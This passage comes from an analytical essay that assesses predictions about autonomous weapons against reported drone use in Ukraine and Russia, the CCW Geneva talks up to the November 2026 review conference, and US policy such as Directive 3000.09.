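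Larger drones rely on autonomy more for the route than for the final approach. The Ukrainian Lyutyi, which flies more than 1,000 kilometres to attack Russian oil refineries, can cover parts of the route by itself, but Bondar found that its final approach was mostly manual. Unmanned attacks also do not have to be autonomous. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi without infantry, using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones that people operated remotely.

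### Reported cases of machines choosing targets

The earliest Ukrainian case depends on the account of one man, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the drone maker Aero Center. He told New Scientist that fully autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers in a single battlefield test. The test took place about two years earlier, according to fivenewscrypto's *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), a repost of a news article. The drones had no connection to an operator and sent back no video. Kokhanovskyy said "Everything it sees will be killed", as quoted in SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered Terminator Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control*.

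Human-operated drones inspected the area afterwards, and Kokhanovskyy put the result at "a couple of soldiers, one truck". No footage shows the strikes. Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably won't, since its official position is that it does not field such weapons (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Kokhanovskyy's account seems plausible but unproved. As a manufacturer, he has a commercial reason to tell it, but he might have claimed more damage if he had invented it.

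The Russian case has better evidence. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza (2026) summarised a New York Times investigation that drew on Ukrainian experts and officials. The drone was one of about six, none of which was transmitting. They had cameras but no antennas for an operator's signals, and each carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a civilian minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer was unencrypted, and the experts said its code showed which kinds of object it had been trained to attack.

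They believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where it would pick out something like a propane tank. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before it got there. So the three people died because of a navigation failure, not because the software mistook them for a target.

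Wreckage is unusually informative here, because a drone without a receiving antenna cannot have been remotely piloted in its last seconds. But the investigators belong to one side in the war, and the Times photographed wreckage from two other drones. Nvidia confirmed only that the pictures showed its product.

It is also debatable whether this drone was "fully autonomous", as several headlines claimed. Under the 2012 directive, the answer depends on whether a person selected the target, and lawyers could disagree about that even with access to the source code. One could argue that the operator selected the petrol station and the drone only chose where to hit it, or that the station was just a location and the drone selected the tank as its target.

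Ukraine was running similar trials. In an interview published on 31 July 2026, the recently ousted defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that Ukraine had used strikes in occupied Crimea to test a drone that chooses its own targets without a radio link, but that the drone was not in mass production (*Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). His account is stronger evidence than Kokhanovskyy's because he had been responsible for the programme and was admitting something his government preferred not to discuss. As minister, he had called cheap drones that search for and destroy targets "the next step", according to dev.ua's *Fedorov*.

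Kryzhanivska (2026) reported in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that used autonomous guidance. Some Russian designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator, using a computer that costs about $100, but this does not establish that the drones over Kyiv selected their own targets. Kryzhanivska also cites the analyst Ivan Luzghin, who thinks Russia is using the city to test the terminal guidance of its jet-powered drones.

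### How far it has spread

In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen identified only a handful of loitering munitions in service that could find and attack targets unaided, all of them Israeli. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions for *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023). In most, the system designated the target and a person still authorised the strike.

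Together, the two surveys suggest gradual change across many countries, with machines taking over the search for targets before the decision to attack. They rely largely on public sources, including makers' descriptions, and the Kargu-2 shows that such sources are not fully reliable. The surveys give better evidence of what a weapon can do than of how soldiers use it.

Bondar concluded in 2025 that true autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield" in Ukraine. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reached the same conclusion after more than a dozen interviews. If Kokhanovskyy's account is true, a test had already happened and neither Bondar nor the interviewees mentioned it. Interviews can miss a small secret programme, but they are unlikely to miss thousands of truly autonomous drones at the front.

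By the summer of 2026 little had changed. Meduza reported that both armies had used machine vision at scale only to lock on to targets that an operator had already chosen. In November an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), reported activists as saying that drones able to strike independently had been deployed in select instances but not widely. The claim takes up one sentence in a story about diplomacy and is given without a count. It is still some evidence, because these activists want a treaty urgently and would gain from describing the weapons as common, though they might also prefer to say that there is still time to act. Their estimate agrees with the evidence from Ukraine and is probably right.

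Small steps toward autonomy were still making news at the end of the year. On 2 December, Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) announced the world's first combat mission by an AI-controlled ground robot, in which the brigade tested autonomous navigation.

### Who led

Anderson and Waxman addressed their advice to the United States, which they called a leader in developing and deploying new weapons, and most of their examples were expensive weapons. The publicly known cases since then mostly involve Israel, Turkey, Ukraine and Russia, and weapons cheap enough to throw away. Fedorov said drones caused about 95 percent of Russian front-line losses, according to NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*. He was promoting a drone-centred strategy, but even a much lower figure would be remarkable.

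The American company Skydio designed its X2 drone around US military requirements from the early 2010s, when the military expected to fight in places with little jamming, such as Iraq and Afghanistan. Bondar reports that in Ukraine the X2 lost its links and damaged the company's reputation. Anderson and Waxman anticipated jamming better than the people who wrote those requirements, but they did not foresee that it would matter most for a drone that one soldier can carry.

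Anderson and Waxman were more accurate in expecting civilian industry to produce technology that armies could adapt. The Jetson Orin is a robotics part, and Skydio's tracking software was first used to follow athletes. The American record may also look thinner than it is, because nobody is collecting wreckage from American test ranges.

### Verdicts on the six claims

1. Autonomy has come in small steps, as predicted. The Fourth Law even has a five-step plan for it, from terminal guidance to automatic take-off and landing. The second half, that no clear line separates human from machine control, is partly borne out. There is a real difference between steering to a target that a person chose and choosing one, but the petrol station shows that people can disagree about what counts as the target. Nobody has given several defence ministries the same list of weapons to sort.

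2. Jamming has pushed people out of the last part of an attack, and that prediction is borne out. The rest is only partly so. In most drones a person still chooses the target, and a shortage of soldiers has driven autonomy as well. Speed has mattered less than the essay suggested, outside air defence. Even there, the operator of a new Ukrainian interceptor selects the incoming drone before software takes over, although the system automates 95 percent of the process, according to prm.ua's *Ukrainian drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheeds*.

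3. Genuine autonomy has stayed rare for more than thirteen years, leaving missile defence aside. This is borne out so far. It is also the verdict most likely to change soon, because both armies in Ukraine have tested the capability and the parts are cheap.

4. The claim that early systems would fight machines, or work away from civilians, is partly right. The Harpy fits it. The tests in Ukraine do not fit well, since one reportedly killed soldiers and another attack took place in a city. The prediction allowed for exceptions, but these came early.

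5. Whether responsible states begin with hard cut-offs is undecidable, because no government has published the relevant code. What Kokhanovskyy described had a boundary around the area and, apparently, no rule against firing when people were present. If Ukraine counts as a responsible state and the account is accurate, that is evidence against the claim. A commander could reply that an area containing only enemy troops needs no such rule.

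6. The spread to less sophisticated powers is borne out for loitering munitions, as Libya showed, though not clearly for machine selection. The unlawful urban weapon is partly borne out. Russia has apparently used a drone in a city that attacks whatever matches its training, with no reported means of noticing bystanders. But its operator chose the site, it was not built to shoot at whoever was firing, and there is no public evidence that Russia has sold it to anyone.

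## The Geneva talks and national rules since 2013

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014, a year after the Hoover essay came out. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose parties add a protocol for each kind of weapon. The 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 1995 they banned blinding lasers before any army had used them. But their latest protocol dates from 2003, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

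### From principles to a draft

The parties held informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, which affirmed that the law of armed conflict applies in full to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. The principles prohibited nothing new, and Anderson and Waxman could have accepted nearly all of them.

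Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* explains that the group then had to prepare a report for the review conference of December 2021, but its members could not agree on one. The conference told them to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (quoted in United Nations, 2022). In 2023 the parties gave the experts a more definite task, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature (United Nations, 2025). This let them draft the contents of a treaty without anyone conceding that there would be one.

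Meanwhile, supporters of a treaty took the subject to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted on a resolution each autumn.

| Year | Main request | For | Against | Abstaining | US vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report on states' views | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
| 2024 | Consultations in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 | For |
| 2025 | Finish the Geneva draft, with a view to negotiations | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |
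| 2026 | Move to negotiations in Geneva | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

The requests became more ambitious, but the majority hardly shrank. In October 2026 only the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted no, and China abstained, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). However, a yes vote committed states to little, because the resolution called for negotiations on "an instrument", which might turn out to be voluntary.

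A better measure of support is how many governments would negotiate on the experts' draft. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (Automated Decision Research, 2026) reports that Brazil spoke for 42 of them in September 2025. By August 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70, which is far fewer than 163. They included 66 parties to the convention, just over half of all parties.

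### The description agreed in September 2026

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. A year earlier, in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Liu (2025) had called the definition a key point of disagreement and doubted that the group would settle the remaining issues.

Their description covers a lethal combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. It excludes attacks where the people planning or carrying them out decide on the specific target and the timing.

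On the last day the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained how to read this. According to the automatic United Nations transcript, he said that the test is what a system can do, and that the group had considered but not adopted tests based on the system's purpose or primary function. People can also choose a "specific group of targets", such as a formation they have identified. But if they name only a class of object and the machine selects which ones to attack, the weapon counts as autonomous.

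This description classifies most of the drones now in use, though like most legal definitions it leaves a few unclear cases. An FPV drone locked on to a truck that its pilot picked falls outside it. The Harpy falls within it because the crew chooses a type of radar signal, not a specific radar. The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia probably does too, but people could still disagree about what its operator had chosen as the target.

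Proof is the harder problem, because a test of capability requires someone to know what the software can do. The dispute over the Kargu-2 shows how difficult that is for outsiders to find out.

### From a total ban to two tiers

In 2012 Human Rights Watch wanted to prohibit all fully autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, had urged limits on autonomy but had not joined the call for a total ban. In May 2021 it recommended what diplomats call the two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Campaigners and many governments moved to the same position. By 2026 Human Rights Watch was asking for a binding instrument to "govern the use" of these weapons (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*).

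The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and autonomous weapons that target people. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which a machine could target people without a serious risk of breaking the law, since some of them will be wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire such weapons.

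For the second tier, the ICRC would allow autonomous attacks only on things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries soldiers but not after they get off, and a weapon launched while they are aboard may not detect the change. The Harpy could stay in service under these rules, but the drones that reportedly killed Russian soldiers in the Ukrainian test could not.

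Earlier drafts included the limit to military objects, but it was gone by July 2026, and the ICRC failed to get a ban on targeting people into the text. After the September session, the ICRC added that the ban on unpredictable weapons had also been dropped, despite wide support. Austria complained of important deletions and of last-minute changes by "a few delegations", according to the transcript of the preparatory meeting, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. France still saw both tiers in the result. The ICRC's complaint seems more accurate, since the surviving prohibitions mostly restate existing law.

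The rest is mostly guidance on complying with the law. Under this guidance, states should use these weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit the types of target, the area and the duration, and be able to switch the weapon off where feasible. They should also guard against operators trusting the machine too much. Turkey insisted that none of this created new obligations.

The result is close to the minimum instrument that Anderson and Waxman sketched with Reisner in 2014. Supporters of a treaty gave up a total ban, and the consensus text then moved most of the way to the position of the ban's critics. The unresolved question was whether any of the text would be legally binding.

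### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The parties were to decide that at their review conference in Geneva, which opened on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a year of negotiations on a protocol. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who chaired the relevant committee, had suggested two years. The United States preferred a voluntary document, which states could update as technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification. It argued that autonomous functions can reduce danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

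| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Binding protocol | 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | Binding protocol | 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | Voluntary document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided legal status | 2028 | 10 days a year |

Russia had told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. It wanted the expert discussions to continue. On the first day of the conference it blocked the agenda. It also kept out observers, including the European Union, so the delegates talked informally, according to Stanciuc (2026), who cites Politico and NPR in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. Russia had also objected to observers in 2024, when it accepted the rules of procedure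 only with restrictions on them, according to Varella (2024) in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*. In 2025 the parties skipped their general debate and finished the annual meeting in 31 minutes, by Reaching Critical Will's count.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the outcome agrees with the Associated Press story and the adopted document.

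A clear majority backed Schialer's plan early in the week. By Thursday evening, delegates had put square brackets, which mark disputed wording, around all its operative parts. Somebody had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". The instrument's main purpose was now to "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". On Friday afternoon a new draft called for a "framework protocol", a term few people in the room seemed to understand.

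Overnight the majority made further concessions. It first replaced the protocol with an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", then dropped the presumption. At about two in the morning the draft read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions"; delegates had heard that its chief negotiator had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Negotiators announced the deal an hour later. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the countries seeking binding rules had feared leaving with nothing.

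The experts must now write the instrument itself and recommend in 2028 whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. They will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and will again decide by consensus. The conference also endorsed the September text.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity. The experts' instructions already used the verb "elaborate" in 2021, but it then applied to "possible measures". They now have to produce an instrument, which is progress, though Russia or the United States can still stop it from becoming law.

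### The three treaty predictions

The forecast that the leading developers would refuse limits has mostly come true so far. The United States, Russia and Israel voted against negotiations, and Turkey said that the experts' work must not become the basis for a treaty. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Japan and South Korea had also resisted binding rules. India wanted further deliberation and no stigma attached to the technology.

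China's position is less clear. It welcomed the September report and called for a mandate that everybody could accept, but abstained in October. Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the Baltic states, all worried about Russia, abstained on the 2024 resolution.

Western Europe is a partial exception. France and Germany both make advanced weapons, but France said it could accept negotiations and later proposed a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany favoured an "international instrument" without insisting on a protocol. None of the seven states that wanted a protocol within a year is a leading developer of autonomous weapons.

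Anderson and Waxman called a shared definition "unattainable", and for a long time this looked right. In 2018 China said that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly that a machine with an off switch would not count. In September 2026 the American delegation celebrated that the group had found an agreed description, which it said had "long eluded us". The United States, Russia, China and Turkey did not block it, so the prediction was wrong about whether states could agree on a description at all.

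The chair called the text a "working characterization", and Turkey accepted it as descriptive and open to revision. Anderson and Waxman could reasonably reply that governments may have agreed to it because it had no consequences for them, and could start disputing the same words once those words decided which of their weapons were illegal. Nobody can rule that out before the parties try to write a protocol. But this is a weaker claim than their original one, because the obstacle would then be states' desire to keep certain weapons rather than the lack of a place to draw a line.

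Anderson and Waxman warned that some parties to a ban would secretly violate it. No such treaty exists, so this remains untested. The nearest recent case is the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving it because of the threat from Russia. Leaving openly is different from cheating in secret, but it is no less worrying for anyone who wants a treaty to hold in a war.

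In November, delegates reportedly spent the night arguing about legal force, specifically whether they were negotiating and whether the result could prohibit anything, rather than where automation ends and autonomy begins. Because the talks required consensus, one government's refusal then settled the matter. Anderson and Waxman were right that reluctant powers would stand in the way of a treaty, but their more distinctive reason, gradual change, does not seem to have been what stopped one.

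The majority could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW without the states that object, as other governments did with landmines. Løvold thinks they will have to. But South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned against moving the talks, and South Korea and India also opposed splitting them up. Russia could not veto a treaty made elsewhere, but it would not be bound by it.

### American policy since 2023

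Anderson and Waxman wanted the United States to lead by setting its own rules and explaining them. In January 2023 the Defense Department revised Directive 3000.09, mostly tidying the 2012 policy. The revision kept the definition of an autonomous weapon, the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the senior review before development and fielding. It added a working group to advise on those reviews and required weapons to comply with the department's ethical principles for artificial intelligence.

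Horowitz still described the directive as current policy when Schneider interviewed him in March 2026. He stressed that it governs how the department develops and fields weapons. Whether a person makes a real decision about using force depends on separate guidance and the law of armed conflict. Schneider asked how much that mattered if the people in charge ignored the law. Horowitz answered that this would be a problem with the Pentagon, not with autonomy. He is right, but answering Schneider's question matters more for a plan that relies on national self-restraint than for a treaty, because without a treaty other governments have no agreed text to cite.

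In October 2026 the Pentagon created an Autonomous Warfare Command. By then the United States had also gone from voting for the UN resolutions of 2023 and 2024 to voting against the next two. One country's policy can evidently change faster than a treaty can, in either direction.

The United States also tried to spread its standards. In February 2023 it launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than fifty states eventually endorsed. They agreed to conduct legal reviews, test systems properly, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and keep the ability to switch a system off. This is the closest anyone has come to carrying out the essay's plan, but the declaration is voluntary, has no inspections, and includes neither Russia nor China.

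### Reviews, a manual and exports

Anderson and Waxman wanted states to rely mainly on national legal reviews instead of a treaty. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its more than 170 state parties to conduct these reviews, but published counts of states known to do so regularly have stayed at around twenty or fewer. A few governments publish their procedures, but hardly any publish results, and the Pentagon has no public list of the weapons that have passed its senior review. States have also been slow to provide the openness about methods that Anderson and Waxman asked for. In September 2026 the United States was still proposing voluntary exchanges of practice as a future step.

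The experts also ran out of time to agree on when a modified weapon needs a new review, as both the American and French delegations acknowledged. If each software update gives a drone only a little more of the pilot's job, and no update seems large enough to require a new legal review, an army could end up with an autonomous weapon that nobody has reviewed as one. The essay used small steps as an argument against a treaty, but they are at least as much of a problem for the reviews it recommended instead.

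The expert guidance is only now appearing. In March 2026 the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, previewed a field manual on autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict, according to UNODA, the UN disarmament office. The manual contains realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, with questions to guide a government's legal analysis. It is more modest than the Tallinn Manual, which stated rules, but it may be more useful to a lawyer assessing a particular weapon.

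No export regime specifically for autonomous weapons has emerged, and Anderson and Waxman had expected one only after states agreed on standards. Such a regime would be difficult to design in any case, because a rule strict enough to keep civilian parts like the Zaporizhzhia drone's minicomputer out of weapons would also restrict many ordinary robots.
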